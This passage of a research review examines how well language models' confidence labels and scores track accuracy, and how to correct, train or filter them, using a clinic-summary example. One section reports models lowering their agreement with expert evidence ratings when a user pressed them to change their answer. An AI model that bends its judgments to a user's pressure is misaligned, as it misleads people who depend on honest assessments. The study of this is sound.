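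Stated confidence was better calibrated than the alternatives. Its average calibration error was 0.166, compared with 0.229 for agreement among five repeated verdicts and 0.235 for the probability of the words "yes" and "no". But its average AUROC on the three sets of questions was only 0.57 to 0.59 for the smaller models and 0.61 to 0.64 for the larger ones. Of all the stated scores and word probabilities, 86% were above 0.8, while accuracy was mostly between 70% and 78%.

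If a school wanted at least 90% of the verdicts it accepted to be right, it could have used the larger models' scores to accept 31% of verdicts on one set of short science answers, but fewer than 4% on long chemistry answers.

*Veri-R1* (2025) suggests that the link between a model's confidence and its accuracy depends on the verdict. It examined the internal scores that two models gave to their verdicts on claims, which are not stated confidence but may share its weaknesses. Higher scores went with higher accuracy when the verdict was "support" or "refute", but with lower accuracy when it was "not enough info". "Not enough info" is the correct verdict on most unsupported inferences, so a checker's confidence may be least useful for the claims that most need checking.

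### The same label on easy and hard tasks

In *VIALS*, Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026) tested a confidence scale on 161 questions about images that biologists use at work, such as microscope pictures and diagrams of DNA. Models rated their confidence from 1 to 5, and the prompt defined each level in words. For example, level 4 meant "likely correct; only limited uncertainty remains".

Seven of the nine models used levels 1 to 3 often enough for a comparison. Their answers at levels 4 and 5 were about 6 to 20 percentage points more accurate than their answers at levels 1 to 3, but even the best model got only 30% of its answers at levels 4 and 5 right. The other two models, Gemini 3.7 Flash and Mistral Medium 3.5, put more than 96% of their answers at levels 4 and 5.

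The researchers collected these confidence ratings only from models answering without tools. When models could use code to crop and measure the images, accuracy rose sharply, from 24% to 66% for Claude Opus 5. The accuracy of each confidence level with tools is therefore unknown and could be quite different.

In *Alvorada-Bench* (Godoy, 2025), 20 models answered 4,515 questions from Brazilian university entrance exams and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. High-confidence answers were correct more than 90% of the time, and accuracy fell steadily as stated confidence fell. Godoy concludes that the models' confidence is well calibrated.

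The models got about 81% of all these questions right, so an accuracy of just over 90% is a smaller improvement than it sounds. Differences between models, whose accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%, may also explain part of the pattern. If the results combine all 20 models and the stronger ones are also more confident, accuracy will rise with confidence even if no single model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. The exams are also public, so some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

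A reader who had learned from the exam questions to trust high-confidence answers would have been wrong at least 70% of the time on the biologists' images.

### How confidence responds to difficulty

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared eleven models' confidence with their accuracy on six sets of questions. They registered their plan before running the study, which makes it harder to choose an analysis that makes the results look better. Confidence averaged 88% and accuracy averaged 79%. Models were overconfident on hard logic puzzles, where they were right 59% of the time, but underconfident on easy science questions.

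The researchers wrote a set of questions about lifespan so that only the difficulty would vary. A model is given a person's sex and current age, predicts the age at death, and gives the chance that its prediction is correct to within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. US life tables give the true chance.

| Allowed error | Average confidence | True chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 34.2% | 9.6% |
| 20 years | 80.5% | 92.0% |

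From the hardest version to the easiest, the true chance rose by 82 points, but confidence rose by only 46. Psychologists have long known of the same pattern in people, which they call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues attribute the effect to confidence being a noisy signal of accuracy, which makes confidence change too little when a task becomes harder or easier.

Two of the six sets involved a passage of text, and they gave opposite results. On reading questions from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, all the models except the smallest were underconfident. These questions require inference, but one of the four options is always right. In the other set, models saw a question, a short passage and someone else's answer, and stated how confident they were in that answer. About half of the answers were false, and the models were overconfident. Labeling the claims in a finished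 summary is more like this second task, because the claim is already written and there is no guarantee that any version of it is correct.

If summaries follow the same pattern, a model will be underconfident about stated claims, which are easy, and overconfident about inferred ones. The two errors could cancel out in an average over the whole summary.

### Differences between models

Five of the eleven models in that study were reasoning models, and their stated confidence on the lifespan questions tracked the true chance far more closely. The correlation between the two averaged 0.94, compared with 0.48 for the other models, and their calibration error was 0.037 against 0.150. Their guesses were hardly any better, averaging 54% against 53%, so a model can be much better calibrated without being much more accurate. At the other extreme, Claude Haiku 3's confidence averaged 80% and barely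 changed with difficulty. Newer models have replaced all eleven, and lifespan is an unusual subject because some of the models may have learned the life tables in training.

Larger model size improved the graders' calibration less consistently. The average calibration error was 0.142 for the larger models and 0.197 for the smaller ones, but on the chemistry answers the errors were closer, at 0.150 and 0.162.

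A more accurate model does not always give more useful labels. Gemini 3.7 Flash tied for the highest accuracy on the biologists' images, but it was one of two models that labeled nearly everything as high confidence.

### Phrases that change their meaning between subjects

Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy of answers marked with a phrase such as "fairly certain" stayed similar on new questions from the same set but not on other sets. Across the sets, the accuracy of a model's phrases correlated with its overall accuracy, at 0.76 on average. These results suggest that models kept using "fairly certain" on subjects they found harder instead of choosing a weaker phrase, so more of those answers were wrong.

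That alone would not have changed the order of the phrases, but the order changed too. Rare phrases did not explain this. When the researchers kept only phrases that a model had used at least 100 times on a set, the average correlation between rankings stayed at 0.21, though it was higher for some models, reaching 0.39 for GPT-4o. More accurate models' phrases generally shifted less between subjects (a correlation of −0.88), but seven models are too few to be sure how strong that relation is.

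Confidence phrases had a lower calibration error than numbers on familiar questions, 8 points compared with 17. But the comparison gave the phrases an advantage, because the researchers set each phrase's value from its measured accuracy on similar questions and used the numbers as stated.

Using three defined labels in a summary avoids some of this trouble, because the model can't choose among dozens of phrases with similar meanings, but the laboratory study suggests that some remains. Answers labeled "high" disagreed with the database up to 5% of the time on one task and up to 10% on the other, although both tasks used the same models and the same kind of record.

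### Matching experts' labels

Koneru and colleagues' test, built from the US National Climate Assessment, measures how often models agree with experts' judgments of the evidence, not whether the claims are correct. The experts labeled 53.9% of the 770 claims "high", so a program that always answered "high" would have matched them that often. Given only the claims and a neutral question, neither Mistral-7B (52.9%) nor Qwen2.5-7B (50.5%) did better. The smallest model in the study, with 270 million parameters, matched the experts on 54.2% of claims whether or not the user pressed it to change its answer, probably because it almost always answered "high".

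More evidence helped most models when the question was neutral, but sometimes made them less accurate when the user pressured them. When the user claimed that researchers thought the evidence was weaker, Gemma 3 12B matched the experts' rating on 27% of claims without any evidence, 17% with the evidence, and 12% with a list of research gaps added. The list may have given the model reasons to agree with the user. Its score rose to 47% when it was also given the experts' explanation of their rating, but such explanations generally include the rating, so the model only had to find it.

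The kind of pressure mattered too. Llama 3.1 8B matched 32% of the claims under a neutral question and 28% when the user cited other researchers, but only 15% when the user doubted the rating. Larger models may be less affected, but these labels changed this much while the claims and evidence stayed the same, so they can't depend only on the evidence.

### A useful ranking or a matter of style

People who rely on confidence labels usually assume that claims labeled with more confidence are at least more likely to be correct. The labels could instead be mostly style, if the model has learned to sound like a confident expert whatever the claim. If they were only style, correct and incorrect answers would get the same labels on average, and AUROC would be close to 0.5.

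| Study | What the model judged | AUROC | Incorrect answers in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | A fan's rating, within one point | 0.69 | 3,387 |
| Meyer and colleagues, biographies | Its own claims about a person | 0.88 | 5 |
| Meyer and colleagues, short questions | Its own answers | 0.94 to 0.96 | 8 or 9 for each model |
| Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues | Whether a student had made a point | 0.57 to 0.64 | Thousands |

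Every AUROC is above 0.5, and accuracy differed between "high" and lower labels in the laboratory study and in most of the models that Lau and colleagues tested. Both findings suggest that the labels are not purely a matter of style. But the highest AUROCs come from easy tasks with few errors. Where the model had to interpret a text and was often wrong, AUROC was between 0.57 and 0.69. At 0.69, a reader who had to choose between a correct and an incorrect inference, and who picked the one with the higher label or tossed a coin for ties, would choose wrongly about three times in ten.

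*Label Over Logic?* (2026) adds some indirect evidence that confidence labels are more than a matter of style. Two open models judged whether arguments contained fallacies and rated their confidence. The ratings partly followed the probabilities the models assigned to their own answers, with correlations of about 0.5 for Qwen and 0.3 for Gemma on arguments that did contain a fallacy. Telling the models that a person or an AI had written the argument made little difference to their confidence. The ratings therefore reflect something about the answer, although a model can also assign a high probability to a wrong answer.

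Other results suggest that confidence labels reflect style. Models put most of their answers at the top of the scale, as with the 93.4% of "inference" labels that Soares de Lima and colleagues reported. Rewording the request moves answers across a cutoff, and a user's opinion can change the label more than the evidence does. The ranking of phrases on one subject does little to predict their ranking on another.

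The two sets of results are compatible if the order of the labels and the accuracy of claims at each label have different causes. Within one task, with one model and one prompt, a claim with a higher label is usually more likely to be correct. How accurate "high" claims are depends mainly on the difficulty of the task, and the model adjusts its labels only slightly for difficulty. It is therefore reasonable to rely on the order of the labels in a clinic's untested summaries, but not to assume that "high" means 90% accurate. The order is also unreliable if the summaries come from different models or prompts, or if the user has told the model which conclusion to expect.

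Labels also seem better at marking missing evidence than bad reasoning, though this is based on only a handful of laboratory records. The models labeled their guesses "low" when the record was nearly empty, but four of them labeled a wrong category "high" when the record contained the evidence against it. If this pattern holds for the clinic's note, a model would be more likely to give "low" to the claim that the clinic is short of money than to the claim that online booking caused the fall, and the board is more likely to believe the claim about booking.

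## Correcting labels and training models to give better ones

If a model's labels correctly rank claims by how likely they are to be true but overstate those likelihoods, the easiest fix is to adjust the labels without changing the model. Improving the ranking takes extra calls to the model or further training. Another approach is to delete doubtful claims until few summaries contain an error, but this can remove most of a summary.

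### Relabeling from an audit

In the earlier example of 30 inferred claims, a check found that fewer claims were correct at every confidence level than the labels indicated. The clinic could keep the labels and print the measured accuracy beside each one.

| Label | Accuracy promised | Accuracy printed after the check |
|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 80% |
| Moderate | 70% | 40% |
| Low | 50% | 10% |

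On these 30 claims, expected calibration error (ECE) falls from 0.27 to zero and the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.16, but AUROC stays at 0.82 because relabeling doesn't move any claim from one label to another. The two wrong "high" claims still have the same label as the eight right ones. The order of the labels would change if, for example, the check showed that "moderate" claims were more accurate than "high" ones.

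The ECE of zero is too optimistic because it was calculated on the same claims that were used to set the new figures. Only one of the ten claims labelled "low" was correct, and the 95% interval for that label's accuracy runs from 2% to 40%, so the clinic should test the printed figures on new claims.

When confidence is a number, a program can fit a curve to the scores instead. Temperature scaling stretches or shrinks all the scores around 50% by one factor, and Platt scaling can also shift them up or down. *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models* tested both on trivia questions, using the probabilities that models assigned to the words in their answers. Platt scaling cut Mistral 7B's ECE from 0.044 to 0.010 and left its AUROC at 0.621. For GPT-4o, it raised ECE from 0.090 to 0.232, again without changing AUROC. A correction can therefore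 make calibration worse, so it needs to be tested on claims that weren't used to fit it.

Relabeling is of little use if a model's confidence barely separates its correct claims from its incorrect ones. *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found that confidence ranked whole lines of text fairly well, but for the smallest claims many models' AUROC was between 0.45 and 0.7. When AUROC is near 0.5, an audit would tend to find similar accuracy for every label, and a reader shown those figures would learn only the overall error rate.

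The corrected figures also may not hold for a new subject. Liu and colleagues found that the accuracy they measured for confidence phrases on one set of questions carried over poorly to another, so the clinic will probably need to repeat its audit when the kind of source changes.

### Comparing a claim with invented alternatives

To separate right and wrong claims that share a label, a program needs more information about each claim. Wang and Stengel-Eskin get it by having the model invent alternatives to a claim and rate each one in a separate request. Their method, DINCO, then divides the model's confidence in the claim by its total confidence in all of them:

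corrected confidence = confidence in claim ÷ max(1, confidence in claim + Σ weight × confidence in alternative)

Suppose a model gives 0.9 to "Online booking was the main cause of the fall", 0.8 to the same claim about text reminders and 0.7 to one about a drop in the number of appointments. If both alternatives have full weight, the total is 2.4 and the corrected confidence is 0.9 ÷ 2.4, or about 0.38. If the model rates the alternatives as implausible and the total is below 1, the confidence stays at 0.9.

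An entailment model sets the weights, giving little weight to an alternative that repeats another or could be true alongside the claim. The example therefore uses "main cause", since online booking and reminders could both have helped. Without the weights, ECE on one set of trivia questions rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

Finally, DINCO averages the corrected confidence with the share of newly sampled answers that agree with the claim. If four of five new summaries also named online booking as the main cause, the result would be (0.38 + 0.8) ÷ 2, or 0.59.

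| Test | ECE, plain confidence | ECE, DINCO | AUROC, plain confidence | AUROC, agreement alone | AUROC, DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.097 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Hard factual questions, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.089 | 0.64 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Claims in biographies, Qwen3-8B | 0.433 | 0.076 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The improvement in calibration is large, but on the biographies, the test most like a summary, DINCO ranked claims no better than agreement among samples. The GPT-4.1 results also relied on token probabilities, which not every commercial service provides. When Wang and Stengel-Eskin used only the model's text, AUROC was 0.61, worse than agreement alone. On trivia, using five alternatives and five samples took about 32% more computation than using ten samples.

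DINCO has no fitted values that could be wrong for a new subject, and it also worked on biomedical questions, but all these tests measured general knowledge. The formula doesn't allow for the possibility that a source supports none of the alternatives. If the model gave 0.9 to online booking and 0.05 to each rival, the total would be 1 and the confidence would stay at 0.9, even though the clinic's note gives no cause. The method can expose a claim that the model accepts only because it appears in the prompt, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently.

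### Combining agreement with a check of each claim

*Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, from August 2026, presents a method that also uses repeated samples. GPT-4o-mini splits an answer into claims of at most 15 words, and each claim gets a score:

confidence = α × share of samples containing the claim + (1 − α) × verification score

The verification score comes from stated confidence for closed models and from token probabilities for open ones. The researchers chose α separately for each model, using held-out questions where they had any. The method can then rescale the scores with a fitted curve. They tested it on trivia and on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around common misconceptions. The table gives ECE, so lower is better.

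| Model | Trivia: uncorrected | Trivia: temperature scaling | Trivia: claim-level | Misconceptions: uncorrected | Misconceptions: temperature scaling | Misconceptions: claim-level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.200 | 0.386 | 0.154 | 0.506 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.044 | 0.042 | 0.123 | 0.241 | 0.057 | 0.376 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.310 | 0.044 | 0.126 | 0.187 | 0.066 | 0.419 |
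| GPT-4o | 0.090 | 0.096 | 0.006 | 0.277 | 0.118 | 0.412 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.067 | not tested | 0.087 | 0.325 | not tested | 0.066 |

The claim-level method did worse than the uncorrected scores in seven of the ten comparisons. Its best result was an ECE of 0.006 for GPT-4o on trivia, but there it ranked less well than the uncorrected scores (an AUROC of 0.62 against 0.77). The comparison isn't quite fair to the claim-level method, because it scores the parts of an answer while the simple baselines score the whole answer.

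On the misconception questions, GPT-4o stated false claims fluently and with high confidence, so the method also gave them high confidence. Cross-examining the model for contradictions gave a much lower ECE, 0.112. Neither set of questions came with a source text, so the results don't show how well the method predicts whether a source supports an inference.

### How a scoring rule rewards accurate confidence

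Training can change the confidence that a model states in the first place. Nobody knows the true probability that a particular claim is correct, so training can't use it as a target. A proper scoring rule needs only the stated confidence and whether the claim turned out to be correct. It gives a penalty whose average is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability.

The Brier penalty, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, is one such rule. Suppose a model is right about 70% of a certain kind of inference and states the same confidence, p, for all of them. Its average penalty is:

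0.7 × (1 − p)² + 0.3 × p² = (p − 0.7)² + 0.21

The table compares this with a penalty equal to the plain, unsquared gap.

| Stated confidence | Average Brier penalty | Average unsquared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 100% | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The best choice is 70% under the Brier penalty but 100% under the unsquared penalty, so training with the unsquared penalty would teach the model to be overconfident.

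Relabeling can't reduce the remaining penalty of 0.21. To reduce it, the model has to separate the more reliable inferences from the less reliable ones. If it could split them into equal halves, one 95% accurate and the other 45%, and state those figures, the average penalty would fall to 0.15.

### Training on short answers

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, apply the Brier penalty to the numbers a model might print. The model assigns a probability to each confidence from 0% to 100%, and the training loss is the average penalty across them:

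loss = Σ (probability of printing confidence i) × (outcome − i)²

The outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so training requires only questions with known answers. Li and colleagues used 2,000 multi-step reasoning questions, and training took four minutes on four GPUs.

On four sets of questions not in the training data, Llama 3.1 8B's ECE fell from 0.19 to 0.04 for trivia, from 0.19 to 0.13 for mathematics, and from 0.38 to 0.20 for misconceptions, but barely changed for questions with hidden reasoning steps. Qwen2.5 7B improved less. Its ECE on trivia was still 0.35 after training, and on mathematics it stayed at 0.13.

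Li and colleagues also asked the trained models to rate their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low" instead of giving a percentage. Averaged over the same four sets, AUROC rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for Llama, from 0.55 to 0.61 for Qwen and from 0.52 to 0.64 for Ministral 8B. Training on numbers therefore improved word labels too, but the labels remained weak. Ministral's were no better than guessing on the questions with hidden steps.

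Someone who can't train a closed model can train a small model to rate the closed model's answers. The trained Llama's ratings of GPT-4o's answers had an average ECE of 0.10 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.16 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own ratings. All these tests checked answers against an answer key, not against a source the model had to summarize.

Guo and colleagues use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many responses and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. If the model states confidence p, a right answer scores 2p − p² and a wrong one scores −p². This is the Brier penalty with the sign reversed, plus one point for a right answer. Expected calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, and accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

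The model must also have learned to separate right answers from wrong ones, because its Brier score was 0.166, whereas stating 36% confidence every time would have given about 0.23. The gains varied across the factual question sets, and the model still assigned moderate confidence to some wrong answers on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries.

### Rewarding a marker of uncertainty

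Guo and colleagues trained another model to print an "uncertain" marker while it reasons. They based the reward on the final answer and on whether the marker appeared.

| | No marker | Marker |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 5 | 3.5 |
| Wrong answer | −2 | 0 |

If the chance of a right answer is *a*, leaving out the marker earns 5*a* − 2(1 − *a*) on average and printing it earns 3.5*a*. The two are equal when *a* is about 0.57. If the marker doesn't affect the answer itself, the reward trains the model to print the marker when an answer has less than a 57% chance of being right. A developer could change the rewards so that this cutoff matches the definition of "low".

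Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but better formatting may explain part of that gain, because the share of responses with a proper final answer line rose from 59% to nearly 100%. The method worked similarly on a second family of models. The tests measured factual correctness, so they don't show whether the marker would appear beside an inference that the source doesn't support.

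### Training on long text

A summary needs a separate confidence for each claim. Band and colleagues introduced linguistic calibration in 2024, and with it the idea of training models to express confidence throughout a long text. They used reinforcement learning to train a model to use phrases such as "I believe" in its answers.

*LoVeC* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) trains a model to put a confidence score from 0 to 10 after every sentence, which is easier for a program to read. During training, a fact-checking model compares each sentence with web pages, and the reward depends on how well the score matches its verdict. The reward is logarithmic, so it penalizes confident errors more severely than the Brier penalty does. For a false sentence, raising the confidence from 90% to 99% increases the Brier penalty from 0.81 to 0.98 but doubles the logarithmic one, from 2.3 to 4.6.

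LoVeC can also score an existing text, such as a finished summary, sentence by sentence. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on descriptions of people and things that users had mentioned to chatbots. They tested it on two new collections, one of biographies and one covering people, cities, films and companies. Rank correlation measures how closely the order of the scores matches the order of accuracy, and 1 is a perfect match.

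| Method | Biographies: calibration error | Biographies: rank correlation | Mixed topics: calibration error | Mixed topics: rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Training by imitation only | 0.26 | 0.56 | 0.26 | 0.53 |
| LoVeC | 0.04 | 0.65 | 0.06 | 0.63 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.30 | 0.64 | 0.23 | 0.63 |

The model learned to rank sentences by imitating correctly scored examples, but only reinforcement learning fixed its calibration. LoVeC ranked sentences about as well as LUQ, the best existing sampling method, and was about 20 times faster when it wrote and scored its own text.

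These are the best results on new material among the training methods, but the new material, like the training material, consisted of encyclopedic facts about named things. The model also scored sentences from memory, without the web pages that the fact-checker used. To train it for summaries, a developer could show the model the source and base the reward on whether the source supports each claim. The model would also learn the checker's mistakes, such as accepting a claim that one event caused another because the source mentions both.

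A single confidence score is too coarse for a sentence like "Missed appointments fell from 120 to 84 because booking moved online", which joins a claim stated in the source to an unsupported one. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) trains a model to list claims with a confidence score for each, then uses the scores to leave out doubtful claims. It also defines correctness by external knowledge rather than by a source the user supplies.

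### A training method that failed its planned test

Repeated sampling is slow, so Cacioli tried to train Gemma 3 4B to state in one response the confidence that would otherwise take ten samples to estimate. Gemma answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the number of right answers set the target confidence, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but counting right answers requires an answer key, so the target contains more information than agreement among the ten answers would.

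The version Cacioli registered in advance failed. AUROC fell from 0.55 to 0.51 and accuracy from 57% to 50%. To avoid training the model on false answers, the plan excluded every question for which the model's most common answer was wrong. This removed 893 questions, including most of those with a 5% target. Nearly all the remaining targets were 95%, so the model learned to output 95%.

Cacioli then put the 893 questions back, which was not part of the registered plan. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.77. It was 0.50 in a control that shuffled the confidence targets among the questions, so the gain didn't come from learning the format. The trained model labeled almost every answer either 95% or 5%. Answers labeled 95% were right 77% of the time, and those labeled 5% were right 22% of the time. Relabeling could correct those numbers, but accuracy on the trivia questions still fell to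 about 50%.

On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects absent from the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.54 to 0.62. Accuracy rose from 54% to 77%, but this gain is hard to interpret because training also changed the format of the answers. The result needs repeating, but the reason for the first failure is clear and applies to summaries. Training data made only from good summaries would contain few wrong inferences, so the model would see few examples of when to use "low".

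### Deleting claims to meet an error target

Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and delete its least certain claims. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, set the cutoff as follows:

1. Collect n texts like those the system will handle, have the model respond to each one, and split the responses into claims.
2. Score every claim, and have people mark which claims are correct.
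3. For each response, find its safe cutoff, the lowest score at which every claim that remains is correct, there and at any higher cutoff.
4. Sort the n safe cutoffs from lowest to highest and take number k, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up and α is the acceptable error rate.
5. Delete every claim in a new response that scores below that cutoff.

The guarantee is:

P(every remaining claim is correct) ≥ 1 − α

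With 19 calibration summaries and an error rate of 10%, k is 18. A new summary also has a safe cutoff, but it is unknown. If the new summary resembles the others, its safe cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined order. The chance that it is no higher than the cutoff in use is therefore 18 in 20, which is the guaranteed 90%.

The argument requires the new texts and the calibration texts to be exchangeable, as if someone had drawn them all at random from the same pile. The guarantee also holds only on average, so summaries of medical records could fail more than 10% of the time if summaries of meeting notes failed less. An empty summary counts as correct because it contains no wrong claims.

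Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4's general knowledge and reasoning, with 50 examples of each task. For biographies, removing about half the claims raised the share of responses without an error from under a third to about 80%. For mathematics, removing about a tenth of the claims raised it by about 15 points. Counting how many of five other responses contained a claim gave a better trade-off than asking GPT-4 for its confidence.

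### Conformal filtering with a source

In *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) later tested the method on whether a supplied text supports a model's claims. They had Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-4o-mini answer 60 questions from each of three collections, using passages found by a search program.

| | No filtering | 90% target | 95% target |
|---|---|---|---|
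| Responses with no unsupported claim | 56% to 76% | 89% to 91% | 96% to 97% |
| Claims kept | 100% | 20% to 60% | 4% to 31% |
| Responses with any claim left | 100% | 32% to 78% | 10% to 51% |

The filter met the target mostly by deleting text. The worst case was GPT-4o-mini on Natural Questions with a 95% target, where fewer than one in ten responses had any content left. Only 72% of the responses that still had content were fully supported, which is within the range for unfiltered responses.

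The small calibration sets cause part of this drawback. With 30 responses and a 95% target, k is 31 × 0.95 rounded up, or 30. The cutoff is therefore the highest of the 30 safe cutoffs, and one bad response can determine it. The scoring is also crude. It depends on how closely a claim's wording resembles a passage relevant to the question, so the claim that online booking caused the fall would probably score well. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether the passages supported them.

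In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) included a task close to summarization, writing a person's biography from their Wikipedia page. They found that a small entailment model scored claims at least as well as much larger language models did, with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The guarantee failed when the new claims differed from the calibration claims. When Chen and colleagues set the cutoff using claims by GPT-4 and applied it to claims by Qwen3-4B, the share of fully correct responses could fall below the target, most noticeably in mathematics. In a separate test, they replaced some correct claims with plausible false ones, and the share dropped sharply. Adding enough false claims to the calibration set restored the guarantee but left many more responses empty. A clinic that changed its summarizing model would therefore need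 a new cutoff, especially if the new model drew more inferences.

Deletion can also leave a conclusion without its premise. For example, "This is a fall of 30%" may remain after the sentence with the two figures is deleted. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) extends the method so that the remaining claims are coherent as well as correct. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) instead limits the loss of important content. Its method builds a summary by deleting sentences from the source, and guarantees with a chosen probability that at least a given share of the important sentences remain. Since it only copies sentences, it doesn't add inferred claims.

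A program can also flag doubtful claims instead of deleting them. *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis* (Goo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) does this for citations in AI-written answers about scientific research. It sets the cutoff using only citations that people have judged unsupported, so that a new unsupported citation has, for example, at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The reader keeps the whole text, but the guarantee doesn't limit how many supported citations are also flagged.

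The guarantee held on new examples that people had labeled. But it depends on how hard the unsupported citations are to detect, so Goo and colleagues advise recalibrating for each new field. The clinic's calibration set would have to include plausible errors like the causal claim, because a cutoff based on obvious inventions like the money claim could miss them.

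## Using the labels to decide what to check

Few readers have time to check every inference in a summary. The measured accuracy of each label helps them choose which ones to check, but the choice also depends on how much harm an error would do and how long a check takes.

### When a check is worth the time

A claim is worth checking when:

chance that the claim is wrong × cost of an error > cost of checking

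Suppose that acting on a wrong claim wastes 50 minutes of the clinic's staff time and that checking a claim takes 2 minutes. If a claim has probability p of being correct, leaving it unchecked loses an average of (1 − p) × 50 minutes. That is more than the 2 minutes a check takes whenever p is below 1 − 2/50, or 96%.

The table applies the rule to each label from the earlier audit example, with a 2-minute check.

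| Label | Accuracy | Average loss if an error costs 50 minutes | Average loss if an error costs 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90% | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Moderate | 70% | 15 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Low | 50% | 25 minutes | 5 minutes |

When an error wastes 50 minutes, the clinic should check every claim, including those labeled "high". When an error wastes 10 minutes, the cutoff drops to 80%, and staff can skip the "high" claims.

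The audit's 95% interval for "high" ran from 84% to 94%, so sampling error doesn't affect either decision. To show that a label passes the 96% cutoff, the clinic would need 93 checks in a row without an error, which would bring the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval up to 96%.

The rule assumes that a check always finds the error. If checks catch only half of the errors, each check is worth half as much, and the cutoff falls from 96% to 92%.

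Some errors also do more harm than others. A wrong percentage may only embarrass someone, but a false claim that online booking caused the fall could persuade the board to change a second clinic. When time is short, staff should start with the claims where a minute of checking prevents the largest expected loss. Suppose 10% of "high" claims and 50% of "low" claims are wrong. If a "high" claim takes 10 minutes to check and would waste 500 minutes if wrong, checking it saves 50 minutes on average, or 5 for each minute of checking. If a "low" claim takes 2 minutes to check and would waste 10 if wrong, checking it saves only 2.5 minutes for each minute of checking, so staff should check the "high" claim first.

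### A score based on decisions

*BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) uses the same reasoning to score a model's confidence. It proposes the Behavioral Alignment Score, which rates confidence by the results of acting on it. A user accepts an answer if the model's stated confidence is at least some cutoff, t, and otherwise ignores it. An accepted answer earns 1 point if it is right and loses t ÷ (1 − t) points if it is wrong. An ignored answer earns nothing.

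With a cutoff of 96%, a wrong answer loses 24 points. The clinic's time savings and losses have the same 1-to-24 ratio. Accepting a correct claim without a check saves 2 minutes, and accepting a wrong one takes 48 minutes more than checking it would have.

Since users have different cutoffs, BAS averages over all of them from 0 to 1. For stated confidence s, this gives:

- right answer: s
- wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

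Here ln is the natural logarithm, which penalizes confident errors heavily. At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one −1.40. At 99%, the scores are 0.99 and −3.62.

BAS, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so a model gets its best average score by stating its true chance of being right. If a model is right about 70% of a certain kind of inference, its average score is 0.34 when it states 70%, 0.29 when it states 50% and 0.21 when it states 90%. Overstating confidence by 20 points lowers the score more than understating it by 20, whereas the Brier score penalizes both equally.

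For the 30 labeled claims in the earlier example, BAS is 0.10 with the promised accuracies and 0.19 with the measured ones, although the measured accuracies come from these same 30 claims.

Wu and colleagues tested 12 models, since replaced by newer ones, on answering questions rather than writing summaries. All 12 scored above zero on medical exam questions and below zero on SimpleQA's short factual questions. A negative score means that a user would have done better, on average across the cutoffs, to ignore every answer.

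BAS also separated models that scored almost the same on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 70B and Mistral Medium had similar accuracy (19% and 20%) and expected calibration error (68% and 69%). But Llama's BAS was lower (−2.97 versus −1.26) because more of its wrong answers had confidence close to 100%.

Asking Llama for three possible answers, with a probability for each, raised its score to −0.25. Recalibrating its original confidence on held-out questions raised the score to 0.02. However, a model that was right 19% of the time and stated 19% confidence in every answer would also score about 0.02. Recalibration stopped users from trusting wrong answers but did little to show them which answers were right.

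The clinic has one cutoff, so an average over all cutoffs could mislead it. A model might do well for users who accept anything above 50% and badly for those who require 96%. The method lets a tester give more weight to the cutoffs that matter.

### Four responses to a doubtful inference

A writer or a program that finds a doubtful inference can remove it, hedge it, show the source passage beside it, or send it to a person to check.

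| Response | Claim it suits | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Remove | The clinic is short of money. | The reader loses any claim that was true and useful. |
| Hedge | Older patients find online booking hard. | Readers interpret hedges differently. |
| Show the passage | The second clinic will switch in June. | The reader has to read it and judge the reasoning. |
| Send to a person | Online booking caused the fall. | It takes the most time, and the person can be wrong. |

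Removal is best for a claim with no basis in the source, because hedging the claim or citing a passage cannot give it one. As a general policy, though, removal can delete most of a text when the filter has a strict error target.

A quoted passage shows the condition missing from the June claim, but not the faulty reasoning in the causal claim. Someone with the clinic's attendance records could check whether the number of appointments also fell.

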